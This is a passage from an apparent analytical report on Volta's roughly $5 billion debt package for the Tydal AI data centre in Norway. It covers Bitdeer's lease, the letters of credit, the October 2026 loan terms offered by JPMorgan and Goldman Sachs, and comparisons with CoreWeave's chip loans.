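This made the debt package more urgent for Volta than an ordinary equipment loan. A company that fails to borrow for its chips can try again a few months later if it still has a building for them, but if Volta failed to arrange the letters, it could lose the building, and then probably the customer too. That may help explain why the banks were later willing to underwrite the $1.3 billion for the lease but offered the larger GPU loan only on a best-efforts basis, though neither bank has given its reasons.

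Bitdeer might hesitate to use its right to end the lease. It would be left with nearly finished halls and no tenant, and it had already told its shareholders about $4.7 billion of contracted revenue. It would more likely give Volta extra time, perhaps in return for higher rent or some cash in advance. But if another company were ready to pay more for the halls, a missed milestone would let Bitdeer end the lease and accept that offer.

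### Bitdeer's own building costs

Bitdeer also had to find money for Tydal. In August it estimated that the remaining construction and fitting-out would cost about $500 million, or roughly $4 million per IT megawatt. Cleary Gottlieb's range for the shell of an AI data centre starts at twice that. Bitdeer's estimate is low because it excludes what the company had already spent, which its managers put at "hundreds of millions of dollars", part of it for the original mine.

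If the first year's rent is $233 million and Bitdeer keeps 90% of it, Bitdeer would recover the remaining $500 million in under two and a half years, before interest and tax. That would help explain why it accepted such a young tenant. Bitdeer's managers said they chose Volta for its customer, its approach to raising money, its favourable terms and its speed, which mattered because the site was due to open in a few months.

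Bitdeer had $496.3 million in cash at the end of June, some of it restricted. The total would almost have covered the work, but the company also had $1.8 billion of borrowings, and its operations had used $158.5 million in three months. It planned to borrow against Tydal instead, and hoped to raise much more than the site needed and spend the surplus on other projects. It had hired banks to lead the financing but had not announced a loan.

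The letters of credit would help Bitdeer borrow. Instead of having to judge whether Volta could pay its rent, a lender could rely on large banks for up to $1.3 billion, more than twice the remaining cost of the building. Volta's right to leave would still limit how much Bitdeer could borrow, because a cautious lender would want its money back within ten years rather than sixteen. *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue* similarly says that the exit turns the lease into "a different asset to borrow against".

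Tydal would support two sets of debt, Bitdeer's for the building and Volta's for the chips. Anthropic's payments are the main source of money for both. If those payments stopped, Bitdeer's lenders could turn to the letters of credit, while the lenders for the chips would have second-hand computers and a claim on Volta.

The two loans also depend on each other before the site opens. Volta needs Bitdeer to have enough money to finish the halls on time. If Volta could not borrow, Bitdeer would have finished halls and a tenant with nothing to put in them.

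On the call, Bitdeer's managers were confident about the building work. They had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times, hundreds of people were working on the site, and an engineering review suggested that they would meet both dates. They also acknowledged "significant work ahead", including commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before any computers arrive. The first halls were due in less than five months, and neither Bitdeer nor Volta had yet announced the loan it needed for them.

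## JPMorgan approaches lenders, August 2026

On 27 August 2026, The Next Web reported that JPMorgan had begun "sounding out lenders" about a $5 billion debt package for Volta. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the financing, who may have been trying to sell the debt or thinking of buying it. JPMorgan and Volta declined to comment.

The article gave no interest rate, repayment date or breakdown of the $5 billion between the lease and the chips. It named no lender that had agreed to take part, and it did not mention Goldman Sachs. The Next Web described Tydal as "the first thing built with this money", but Volta did not have the money yet.

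### What it means to lead a loan

According to the headline, JPMorgan "leads" the package. A lead bank designs a loan and looks for lenders. It may also lend its own money or promise to, but it doesn't have to. The law firm Willkie, which advised JPMorgan on a loan to the neocloud Lambda, calls the bank both "lead lender" and "lead arranger" (Willkie, 2026), so JPMorgan both lent money and recruited other lenders in that deal.

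Headlines also use the word for deals at very different stages. Almost a year before the Volta news, Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) reported that JPMorgan and MUFG were leading the $38 billion package for data centres tied to Oracle, and that several banks had already committed to a $23 billion loan for the Texas campus. The table compares some of JPMorgan's AI loans by date and stage.

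| Borrower | Amount | Date | Stage at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres tied to Oracle | About $38 billion | September 2025 | Banks had committed to $23 billion |
| Lambda | $1 billion, up from $275 million in August 2025 | May 2026 | Closed |
| Global AI | $441 million | 10 August 2026 | Closed |
| CoreWeave | $2.6 billion | 10 August 2026 | Closed |
| Volta | $5 billion | 27 August 2026 | JPMorgan was approaching lenders |

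Volta's loan was the furthest from completion. Lenders could still decline without penalty, and nobody had reported that JPMorgan had promised to cover any shortfall, so the $5 billion was only what Volta hoped to borrow. That figure barely changed; 李 gives the total in October as $5.012 billion.

### Two sums of $5 billion

Volta had announced its $5 billion programme with Azora three weeks earlier. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had said whether JPMorgan was selling that same financing to lenders or raising another $5 billion.

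It was reasonable to suspect that the two were the same. The amounts matched, and The Next Web had reported on 4 August that Azora's money came from a mix of banks, which could have included JPMorgan.

The amount also looked too large for Tydal alone. By Cleary Gottlieb's estimate, a complete 133-megawatt data centre would cost $2.8 billion to $4.1 billion, and Bitdeer was already paying for the building. A lender who knew only the total might well have concluded that Volta was borrowing for several sites.

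However, Verdict had reported that Azora's money was for later sites, and Raghuram and Xu had described it as equity to go with "senior infrastructure debt led by international banks". Senior debt is debt that the borrower must repay before its other obligations. Based on that description, JPMorgan could instead have been raising the senior debt to go with Azora's equity at those later sites.

JPMorgan was probably raising a second $5 billion, for a site outside the Azora programme. On the October terms, 李 ties the whole package to the Norwegian site, and DiMauro and Hoffman also link the debt to Norway.

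The total was so large partly because the terms would keep $1.3 billion in the bank for the letters of credit. The $3.7 billion left to spend is still a lot for the computers alone, perhaps because Nvidia's newest chips cost more than the ones Cleary Gottlieb used in its estimate.

Raghuram and Xu wrote that Volta had assembled the project equity for Tydal, but did not say who provided it, and this is still unclear. Azora, already a shareholder in Volta, is one candidate. The more equity a project has, the safer its lenders are. If lenders provided $80 of a project's $100 cost, for example, its value could fall by a fifth before they lost anything, compared with only a twentieth if they provided $95.

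At least part of Azora's $5 billion appears to be equity, and in August JPMorgan was still looking for lenders for the other $5 billion. The two sums therefore can't be added together and described as $10 billion of borrowing by Volta.

### What JPMorgan could earn

JPMorgan had advised Volta on the lease and was now looking for lenders, and its affiliates were to help arrange the letters of credit. Banks normally charge for all this work, but nobody has published the fees. A 2% fee for arranging the debt, for example, would come to $100 million, which JPMorgan would have to share with any other arranger. A 1% annual fee on the letters of credit would bring in $13 million a year while they stayed at full size.

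Volta could also become a valuable client. It aims to deploy multiple gigawatts by 2030, according to StorageReview. If every site needed as much debt per megawatt as Tydal, two gigawatts would require about $75 billion. Volta may never build nearly that much, but the bank that financed its first site would have a good chance of being asked to finance the next.

These fees also gave JPMorgan a reason to want the deal to happen. If it had advised Volta to walk away from the lease, it would have had no letters of credit to arrange and no debt to sell. Nothing suggests that it gave Volta bad advice.

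### What JPMorgan could lose

Bitdeer said that affiliates of JPMorgan and another institution would arrange the letters of credit, which leaves open whether JPMorgan would issue them. If it did and Bitdeer drew $325 million, for example, the bank would recover that amount from cash that investors in the term loan C had put up.

This protection depends on finding those investors. If JPMorgan had to put up $400 million of the $1.3 billion itself, it would bear about $100 million of the $325 million loss. In August, nobody had reported that JPMorgan had accepted this risk. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs accepted it in October, when they underwrote the term loan C.

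Selling a loan doesn't always remove the bank's risk. If a credit fund buys $100 of Volta's debt using $50 borrowed from JPMorgan, and both Volta and the fund then fail to repay their debts, JPMorgan may lose some of the $50 even though it sold the Volta loan. 李 cites a Bank of England warning about this kind of indirect exposure. He also reports that JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, has described the bank's exposure to AI as spread across construction loans, stock markets and the credit lines that companies use for daily expenses.

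JPMorgan has also had trouble with another data centre loan. In 2025, it and Citigroup lent to an operator that did business with Megaspeed, which later became the centre of a scandal involving Nvidia, according to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. Volta's reported customer is much better known than Megaspeed, but that one customer would provide nearly all of the borrower's income.

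### Competition for lenders' money

Companies had borrowed roughly $600 billion for data centres and AI since the previous year, according to The Next Web. Volta's $5 billion package was less than 1% of that amount. The Next Web also cites a Bloomberg forecast that the whole buildout will cost nearly $5 trillion by 2030. Lenders had money for AI, but they could choose among many borrowers with longer track records.

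Those borrowers included some of the richest companies in the world. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised nearly $302 billion by 22 July, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). It quotes Moody's analysts who still considered most of these companies' credit very strong but saw "a material shift" in their balance sheets.

*The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reported in July that investor demand was falling sharply as the hyperscalers issued more bonds. Many funds limit how much they hold in one industry, so a fund that had bought a lot of Meta's or Oracle's debt might have had little room left for Volta's. If the hyperscalers also had to offer higher interest rates, investors would expect an even higher rate from Volta, which had no track record.

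Stack Infrastructure, Blue Owl's data centre business, was also seeking a loan of about this size. On 30 July, *Blue Owl's Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the request. Stack had raised $2.1 billion in February.

Lenders could also get exposure to Anthropic elsewhere. Three days before the news about Volta, International Business Times' *Broadcom Could Raise Up to $80 Billion* (2026) described a financing linked to the chip company Broadcom and Anthropic's expansion. About $45 billion would be senior debt and $35 billion junior debt, which borrowers repay after senior debt and which usually earns more interest. The full $80 billion would be 16 times the size of Volta's package.

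Anthropic had also signed a 20-year, $9.1 billion deal with the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms and a $45 billion deal with the London company Nscale, according to The Next Web. If those suppliers borrow, their lenders will also depend on Anthropic's payments. A lender that wanted to limit its exposure to Anthropic might therefore have turned Volta down even if it liked the Norwegian project.

### JPMorgan's loan to Global AI

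On 10 August, the day CoreWeave's loan closed, Global AI (2026), which builds AI infrastructure for companies and governments, announced that it had closed $441 million in financing. JPMorgan led the debt and several other lenders took part, according to 中财网's *摩根大通领投AI新企44亿美元债务融资* (2026). The article's headline mistakenly gives the sum as $4.4 billion, but its text has the correct figure.

AInauten News' *JPMorgan Leads $441 Million Debt Deal for AI Infrastructure Firm* (2026) takes the deal as a sign that lenders now think they can safely assess and lend against AI infrastructure. Global AI was two years old, so the loan does show that JPMorgan could find lenders for a young company.

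Global AI's loan is a weak precedent for Volta, however. 中财网 reports that Global AI had $6.2 billion of contracted revenue and had already built and delivered projects worth $1 billion. Global AI borrowed about 7 cents for each dollar of contracted revenue, while Volta wanted 50 cents, or 37 counting only the GPU loan. The comparison is rough, because Global AI may have other debts and its loan may depend on only some of its contracts. But Volta was asking for more than 11 times as much and had not delivered anything.

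### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

Also on 10 August, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. According to the announcement published by Apollo (2026), outside investors are to provide the money "over time", and Nvidia's customers are to get it at "attractive rates". The firms had signed memorandums of understanding but had not yet completed final agreements.

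The $500 billion plan is nearly as large as all AI borrowing since the previous year, but it is unclear how much of it would be new borrowing. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that few details were available about timing or structure, and that executives indicated many deals already in progress could count towards the total.

A person familiar with the plan told Brush and colleagues that a special company might issue debt, perhaps tens of billions of dollars at a time, to buy computing equipment and lease it to Nvidia's customers. The equipment would be the collateral, and if one customer stopped paying, the company could lease it to another.

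Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls computing power "fungible and transferable across customers and operators" in the announcement. That is a good argument when one customer fails and others are waiting for chips. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, many lenders would be looking for new customers at the same time. Tydal's lenders would also have to move the chips out of Bitdeer's building or agree on rent with Bitdeer.

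Felix Wang, an analyst at Hedgeye Risk Management, told Brush and colleagues that the plan in effect makes Nvidia's products cheaper without cutting their prices. He warned that it also makes demand for chips depend more on credit. If interest rates rose or lenders became nervous, companies that had planned to buy chips with borrowed money would buy fewer.

Volta seems to be the kind of customer the plan is meant for, since the announcement lists "AI clouds" among those who could benefit. Volta's founders also used to work at Brookfield, one of the plan's partners. But nobody has linked Volta's debt to the plan, and JPMorgan is not part of it. Goldman Sachs is the only bank involved in the plan, and it hopes to lead the sale of the plan's public debt.

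Huang wrote that Nvidia might provide financing support for "up to 25% of an opportunity". For Volta's GPU loan, that would be about $900 million. Volta was proud of arranging Tydal without a backstop from Nvidia, but lenders who expected deals with such support might have preferred to wait for them.

Volta could not easily wait because the plan's first deals were still months away, Bitdeer could end the lease if the letters of credit were late, and half of Tydal was due to open on 31 December.

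## The terms offered to lenders, October 2026

The press reported the price and structure of Volta's debt on 13 October, a day before lenders had to commit. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were marketing two six-year loans together, worth a total of $5.012 billion. The terms come from PitchBook LCD, a service that tracks the loan market, and the banks' promises from Bloomberg.

| | Term loan C | GPU loan |
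|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.3 billion | $3.712 billion |
| Purpose | Cash collateral for the letters of credit behind the lease | About 36,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Spread over SOFR | 625–650 basis points | 625–650 basis points |
| Price per $100 of debt | $97–$98 | $97–$98 |
| Yield to maturity | 11.21%–11.75% | 11.21%–11.75% |
| Credit rating | None | None |
| Banks' promise | Underwritten | Best efforts |

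The spread and price were still ranges because the banks were testing what lenders would accept. Volta would pay 625 to 650 basis points over SOFR and receive $97 to $98 for every $100 it owed.

Because of the discount, Volta would receive $3.60 billion to $3.64 billion from the GPU loan, before fees, but owe $3.712 billion. The term loan C would bring in $1.26 billion to $1.27 billion. If the banks wanted the letters of credit fully backed by cash, Volta would have to provide another $26 million to $39 million itself.

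The two loans have the same price, which is odd because they pay for different things. The GPU loan buys machines that lenders can seize and sell. The cash from the term loan C stays in the bank unless Bitdeer draws on the letters. 李 describes the term loan C as a first-lien loan, which means no other lender can claim the assets that secure it before its investors do, but does not say whether those assets include the GPUs. The banks may have set the same price because if either loan failed, it would probably be because Anthropic had stopped paying Volta.

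### How the yield adds up

The yields are quoted without the level of SOFR that the banks assumed, but the other figures imply it was about 4.5%.

A lender who buys $100 of the debt on the terms cheapest for Volta pays $98. With SOFR at 4.5% and a spread of 6.25%, Volta pays 10.75% interest, or $10.75 a year, and repays the full $100 after six years. The interest alone is a return of 10.97% a year on the $98, and the $2 gain at repayment raises this to about 11.23%.

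| | Cheap end for Volta | Expensive end for Volta |
|---|---|---|
| SOFR (assumed) | 4.50% | 4.50% |
| Spread | 6.25% | 6.50% |
| Interest Volta pays | 10.75% | 11.00% |
| Added by the discount | 0.48% | 0.72% |
| Yield to maturity | 11.23% | 11.72% |
| Yield quoted to lenders | 11.21% | 11.75% |

Loan investors often use a quicker method, assuming that the borrower will repay after about four years and dividing the discount by four. That gives 11.25% and 11.75%, so the answer is again close to 4.5%.

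The 4.5% is probably the average SOFR that the market expected over the six years. According to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*, the Federal Reserve had recently raised interest rates and investors increasingly expected another rise soon. If SOFR averaged 5.5% instead, Volta would pay about $37 million more on the GPU loan and $13 million more on the term loan C in the first year, though the deposit would also earn more. Volta could avoid this risk with an interest rate swap, a contract in which it would pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the floating rate.

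### Credit ratings

Neither loan had a credit rating, which 李 notes may limit the number of possible buyers. Many loan funds can hold only a small share of unrated debt, and insurers usually have to set aside more capital against it. Without a rating, lenders also have to do all the analysis themselves, and they had little time before the deadline.

DiMauro and Hoffman present a credit-rating provision and the high interest rates as signs that lenders were skittish. Such provisions usually tie a borrower's costs or duties to a rating. For example, the borrower may have to get a rating by a certain date and pay a higher spread if it doesn't or if the rating is poor. An extra 50 basis points on the GPU loan would cost Volta about $19 million a year.

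The provision's effect depends on whose rating it refers to. A test of Volta's own debt rating would give lenders an outside opinion later and perhaps make the loan easier to resell. A test of Anthropic's rating would protect them against the larger risk, because Anthropic's payments are supposed to repay the debt. Volta could influence its own rating, for example by keeping more cash in the project, but not Anthropic's.

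In September, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers were pressing for both companies to win investment-grade ratings quickly. Three days after Volta's deadline, EconoTimes reported in *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) that the rating agency KBRA had given Anthropic a BB+, one step below investment grade. KBRA had relied on selected company data, according to the Financial Times.

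Volta's customer was rated BB+, a respectable grade for a young company with very large commitments and much better than Volta could expect alone. But BB+ is one notch below BBB–, which many lenders treat as a firm threshold because their own rules let them hold far more debt rated at or above it.

### One year at Tydal

Whether Volta can afford these terms depends on how much money the site makes. No accounts exist yet, so the following estimate rests on several assumptions.

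All of Tydal is open for a full year, and the whole $10 billion contract is for Tydal. Anthropic pays the same amount every year for the full capacity, whether or not it uses it. Rent is $233 million, the first-year figure. The halls draw their full 133 megawatts all year at $44 per megawatt-hour, which is Bitdeer's average across its sites and may not match the price in Norway. Interest is 10.9%, about the middle of the offered range. Volta pays only interest on the term loan C, since the cash in the bank should repay the principal.

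The estimate also depends on the GPU loan's repayment schedule, which 李 does not give. The first column of the table is based on six equal yearly payments, like those on an ordinary mortgage. The second is based on Volta repaying 1% of the loan a year and the rest at the end.

| First full year | Equal payments | Most principal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from Anthropic | $1,667 million | $1,667 million |
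| Rent | –$233 million | –$233 million |
| Electricity | –$51 million | –$51 million |
| GPU loan, interest and principal | –$875 million | –$442 million |
| Term loan C, interest | –$142 million | –$142 million |
| Left over | $366 million | $799 million |

With equal payments, Volta would have $366 million left, or 22% of its revenue, to cover staff, maintenance, insurance, bank fees and tax. The $1.3 billion in the bank would earn interest, though. At 4%, for example, it would earn $52 million, which would cut the net cost of the term loan C to about $90 million.

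Lenders compare the cash available for debt payments with the payments due. After rent and electricity, Volta would have $1,383 million to cover payments of $1,017 million, a ratio of 1.36. That is just above the minimum lenders set for a similar loan. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's borrowing unit must keep this ratio at 1.35 or more. CoreWeave also guarantees that loan, so its lenders have a larger company to turn to.

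Volta's ratio is overstated because it leaves out running costs. If staff, maintenance and insurance cost just $50 million a year, the ratio would fall to 1.31. The lenders may have accepted a lower minimum, or they may have counted the interest on the deposit, which would bring the ratio back to about 1.36.

A fall in revenue of about a fifth would use up nearly all of the surplus. That could happen if Anthropic used only 80% of the computers and didn't have to pay for the rest, or if a fifth of the contract were for another site. In either case revenue would be $1,333 million, and Volta would have $33 million left before running costs. A doubling of the electricity price would reduce the surplus much less, to $315 million, even if Volta had to bear the whole increase.

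Raising the interest rate by one percentage point would add $13 million to the interest on the term loan C and only about $25 million to the equal yearly payment on the GPU loan, most of which is principal. Volta would still have about $328 million left, so it could afford to offer a somewhat higher spread to attract more lenders.

Volta would have to pay any higher interest out of its own profit, unless its contract with Anthropic lets it pass on the increase. 李 reports an argument by Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs, who cites Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, that leading AI labs with large revenues can bear expensive financing because demand for computing still exceeds supply. Goldman was helping to sell the loan, so it had a reason to favour this argument. The argument may be true of a contract that a lab signs after the supplier knows its borrowing costs. But Volta announced its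 contract in August and learned what its debt would cost in October, when it could no longer charge Anthropic more unless the contract allowed it.

### The first months

Volta would have less money left in its actual first year than the estimate suggests, because half the site is not due to open until the end of March 2027. If Anthropic started paying for each half on the day it opened, Volta would earn about $1,458 million in 2027. After full debt payments and lower rent and electricity costs, it would have about $190 million left.

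Even that assumes the computers work from the first day. Engineers normally need weeks or months to install and test a cluster of this size. If the whole site started three months late, Volta would lose about $417 million of revenue and save only about $71 million in rent and electricity, which would wipe out nearly all of a normal year's surplus. Anthropic might make up the lost months at the end of the contract, but the lenders would want their payments before then.

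Volta would also owe interest before it earned anything. If it drew both loans in full, interest would cost about $46 million a month, so the $300 million it raised from shareholders would cover six to seven months of payments. Lenders to projects of this kind usually let the borrower draw money in stages and postpone the first repayments of principal. Volta could save a good deal of interest by drawing the money for the second half of the chips only when it needed them.

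### When the principal falls due

If Volta repaid most of the principal at the end, it would have more cash in the early years (second column of the table). In the first year it would have $799 million left instead of $366 million. But it would owe about $3.5 billion on a single date.

A six-year loan made in late 2026 would fall due in late 2032. If Anthropic's six-year contract began when the halls opened, it would end between December 2032 and March 2033. Volta would have to repay $3.5 billion at about the time its only announced customer could leave. It would owe nearly $98,000 per chip, and the chips would be almost six years old.

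Volta could in principle save enough to repay the GPU loan. Over six years, it would have about $1.3 billion left after rent, electricity, all interest and the loan repayment, but before other running costs and tax. With equal payments, it would have about $2.1 billion left, because it would repay the lenders sooner and owe $0.8 billion less in interest.

Volta's shareholders would want to spend the early surplus on new sites. If they did, Volta would have to borrow again in 2032 to repay the old loan, and a new lender would want to know who would rent the old chips. Lenders can prevent this with a cash sweep, which requires the borrower to use spare cash to repay the loan early. They can also limit dividends until the debt is small enough.

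Other recent chip loans suggest that Volta's lenders would want their principal repaid steadily. BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp* describes a loan that Lambda must repay in full by the end of its term, on a schedule matched to its customer's payments. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the recent loans CoreWeave guarantees are repaid monthly over about four and a half years. SpaceX repays its GPU lease over 4.75 years.

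The quoted yield is weak evidence that Volta will repay the loan at the end rather than in equal payments. With equal payments, lenders would recover the discount sooner, so the same spread and price would yield roughly 11.5% to 12.1% if SOFR were 4.5%, which fits the quoted yield less well. But the banks may have assumed a lower SOFR, or used the same formula for this loan as for the term loan C, which almost certainly falls due all at once.

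Volta could hardly afford to repay as fast as CoreWeave. Monthly payments over four and a half years would cost about $1.05 billion a year, leaving less than $200 million for everything else. Its cash would cover its debt payments only about 1.16 times, below the 1.35 in CoreWeave's loan. This may be why the banks offered six years, even though the longer term left lenders exposed to older chips.

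Even a shorter loan can outlast its customer contracts. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave's August loan matures in about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three. CoreWeave therefore has to find new customers while it still owes money. Volta's loan and contract match much better, if Volta repays the loan gradually over its term.

The term loan C falls due after six years, but Volta cannot leave the building without a fee until year 10. If Bitdeer still required the letters of credit in year 7, Volta would have to replace up to $1.3 billion of collateral just as Anthropic's payments stopped. It could use savings from the first six years, if it had kept them. Otherwise it would need lenders to guarantee its rent when it might have no customer.

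### What each chip earns and owes

If 36,000 GPUs run for all 8,760 hours of a year, they provide about 315 million GPU-hours, so Anthropic's $1,667 million a year comes to about $5.28 per GPU-hour.

The $5.28 price of an hour of computing at Tydal covers the chip, the rest of the server, the network between servers, the building, cooling, electricity, software and support, as well as Volta's financing costs and profit. With equal repayments, more than half of it would go to lenders, with $2.77 going to the GPU lenders and $0.45 to the investors in the term loan C. Rent would take $0.74 and electricity $0.16, leaving $1.16 for other costs and profit.

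But no chip runs every hour of the year. If Anthropic paid the same total and the GPUs were available only 90% of the time, each usable hour would cost $5.87. The figure of 36,000 is also approximate. If some of the contract were for other sites, Tydal's real price per hour would be lower.

The GPU loan comes to about $103,000 per chip. That is a lot for one processor, presumably because the loan also pays for the servers and networking the chips need. The figure excludes Bitdeer's building. It also excludes the term loan C, which would add another $36,000 per chip, for a total of about $139,000.

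The $103,000 is debt, which would equal the cost only if lenders paid for everything. Cape Fear Advisors found that lenders in CoreWeave's August loan advance 70% of the cost of the GPUs. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of its leased equipment upfront, and the lessor finances the rest.

If Volta's lenders had also limited their loans to 70% of the equipment's cost, the equipment would have to cost about $5.3 billion, or $147,000 per GPU, and someone else would have to provide $1.6 billion. At 85%, the equipment would cost about $4.4 billion and someone else would have to provide about $650 million. Volta's shareholders had put in $300 million altogether. Unless Volta had found substantial other equity for the project, its lenders would be paying for more than 90% of the equipment.

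Lending 92% of the equipment's cost would leave lenders little protection if the chips lost value quickly. With equal payments, Volta would repay about 13% of the loan in its first year. If the equipment lost a quarter of its value in that time, selling it would not cover the remaining debt.

### Why the banks guaranteed only the smaller loan

A bank that arranges a package like this normally underwrites all of it. *不再兜底 高盛摩通拒絕承銷一筆SI晶片貸款*, an article in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, calls the decision to guarantee only $1.3 billion a rare step to limit the banks' exposure. It describes JPMorgan and Goldman as scaling back their underwriting, which may mean they had considered guaranteeing the whole $5 billion.

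Underwriting can leave a bank with debt it doesn't want. Santander, for example, had to keep part of a $2.7 billion financing for the buyout of the software company Verint, according to Bloomberg's *Loan Investors Learn to Say ‘No’ More Often* (2025). For Volta, full underwriting would have exposed JPMorgan and Goldman to nearly four times as much debt as they accepted.

A bank would also face very different risks on the two loans if it couldn't sell them. If it had to keep part of the GPU loan, it would have paid out cash, secured mainly by chips that lose value every month. With the term loan C, it would in effect be guaranteeing Volta's rent itself. It could lose the full $1.3 billion in the worst case, but it would have some warning.

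The smaller loan was more urgent because Bitdeer could end the lease if the letters of credit were late. Volta may have insisted on a guarantee for this loan because it would be harder to find another building with power than another lender.

The split was still bad news for Volta and a warning to investors. The two banks knew the lease, the customer contract and the borrower better than any outside lender, yet they would not promise to hold the larger loan at a yield above 11%. Their refusal need not mean they thought the loan was bad, since banks have limits on how much they may lend to one industry, and both had many other AI deals to sell. A fund without such limits could reasonably buy the loan.

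Even the guaranteed $1.3 billion had not yet been paid out. Banks attach conditions to underwritten loans, which can take months to reach the borrower. For example, banks underwrote a $3.1 billion loan in September 2026 for ZanKore, an Indonesian project supported by Nvidia. They missed their October target for selling it on, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and by early December it had still not closed or paid out.

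### If lenders wanted less than $3.7 billion

The GPU loan depended on what investors offered by 5 p.m. on 14 October. If they offered too little, the banks would probably first try a higher spread or a lower price. Volta could afford a higher spread, as the yearly figures show, but a lower price would affect it sooner. If the loan sold at $95 instead of $98, Volta would receive $111 million less at the start and would have to cover the difference itself or buy fewer chips.

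Better terms help only if lenders are willing to take part. In August and September 2025, borrowers withdrew six American loan offerings, according to Bloomberg. One was a $1.55 billion deal by Station Casinos to reprice its existing debt. Station Casinos still had its casinos and its old loan after the withdrawal, whereas Volta had no old loan to fall back on.

If lenders had offered only 70% of the money, or about $2.6 billion, Volta would have been $1.1 billion short, more than three times what it had raised from shareholders. It could have asked shareholders for more, or asked Nvidia or Dell to let it pay later for the equipment. It also had the separate $5 billion programme with Azora, but had announced that for other sites.

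Otherwise Volta would have had to buy fewer chips. With 25,200 GPUs instead of 36,000, revenue would fall by 30%, to $1,167 million. Electricity costs and payments on the GPU loan would fall in proportion, but the rent and the interest on the term loan C would stay the same, because Volta would still be renting the whole building. Its surplus would fall by 61%, from $366 million to about $144 million. This assumes that Anthropic would accept less computing than it had ordered, which it might not have to do.

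Volta could have gained time by buying its GPUs in two stages, because the second half of the site was not due until the end of March 2027. It could have bought about 18,000 first, for roughly $1.9 billion, and borrowed for the rest once Anthropic had started to pay. Lenders would then have had a working data centre to inspect. But Volta would have had to pay more than its share of the fixed costs in the meantime, and it would have depended on credit still being available a few months later.

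The worst result for Volta would have been completing the term loan C but selling none of the GPU loan. It would have owed about $142 million a year in interest on cash it could not spend, less whatever the deposit earned, plus rent of about $19 million a month once the whole site opened. A careful lender would have guarded against this by making each loan conditional on the other. That would have protected investors in the term loan C, but a shortfall in the GPU loan could then have caused the lease to fail too.

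## Why the loan cost more than other AI loans

In October 2026, Volta offered lenders almost twice the yield that CoreWeave had agreed to pay in March. Both companies were borrowing to buy Nvidia chips, with loan terms of about six years. The table compares Volta's GPU loan with the large chip loans CoreWeave raised that year.

| Loan | Size | Customer | Rating | Spread, basis points | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
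| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 | 225 | About 5.9% on the fixed-rate part |
| CoreWeave, May | $3.1 billion | Two companies below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | 450 | – |
| CoreWeave, August | $2.6 billion | Various AI, finance and technology companies | Ba2 / BB+ | 550 | About 10.44% |
| Volta, October (offered) | $3.7 billion | Anthropic, reportedly | None | 625–650 | 11.21%–11.75% |
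| CoreWeave, December | $4.35 billion | Meta | Investment grade | 300 | About 7.4% (estimate) |

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs knew this market well. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion* lists both among the banks on the March loan.

CoreWeave began marketing its latest loan in late November, seeking $4.3 billion at a spread of 325 basis points. Investors ordered more than $10 billion of it, and the spread fell to 300, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The yield on the first terms was 7.6% or more, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026), so the 7.4% in the table is an estimate for the final terms.

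Spreads are easier to compare than yields because expectations for SOFR changed during the year. Volta's spread was 400 to 425 basis points above CoreWeave's in March. Of that difference, 225 points had appeared by May, when CoreWeave borrowed against weaker customers. Another 100 came between May and August, and the remaining 75 to 100 is the gap between Volta's loan and CoreWeave's August loan. Several things changed at each step, so these figures are only a rough guide to the causes.

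### The customer's credit

Lenders doubled CoreWeave's spread between March and May, although the market was not getting worse. Demand for the May loan was so strong that CoreWeave cut the spread by 50 basis points during the sale. The biggest change was the customers who would pay for the computing. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt* describes the May customers as two large companies without investment-grade ratings.

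According to CoreWeave, the March loan was also non-recourse, meaning lenders have a claim on the project but not on the rest of the company. They accepted a low rate anyway because they were relying on Meta.

CoreWeave's own credit is poor. At the start of December its unsecured bonds yielded about 16%, more than twice as much as its new Meta loan. Lenders therefore charge far more when repayment depends on CoreWeave as a whole than when it depends on a single contract with Meta.

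A strong customer also lets a neocloud borrow a larger share of what it spends. One of CoreWeave's older loans advances 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another, according to company filings cited in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The customers are reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively. Volta may have wanted lenders to cover more than 90% of the cost of its equipment, even though Anthropic's credit is much closer to OpenAI's than to Microsoft's. Volta's rate may therefore be high partly because its owners were putting in so little money.

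### What a backstop is worth

Anthropic's own chip financing is the clearest test of how much a backstop lowers the cost of debt, because investors lent both with and without one in the same deal. Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the lease payments to repay the investors.

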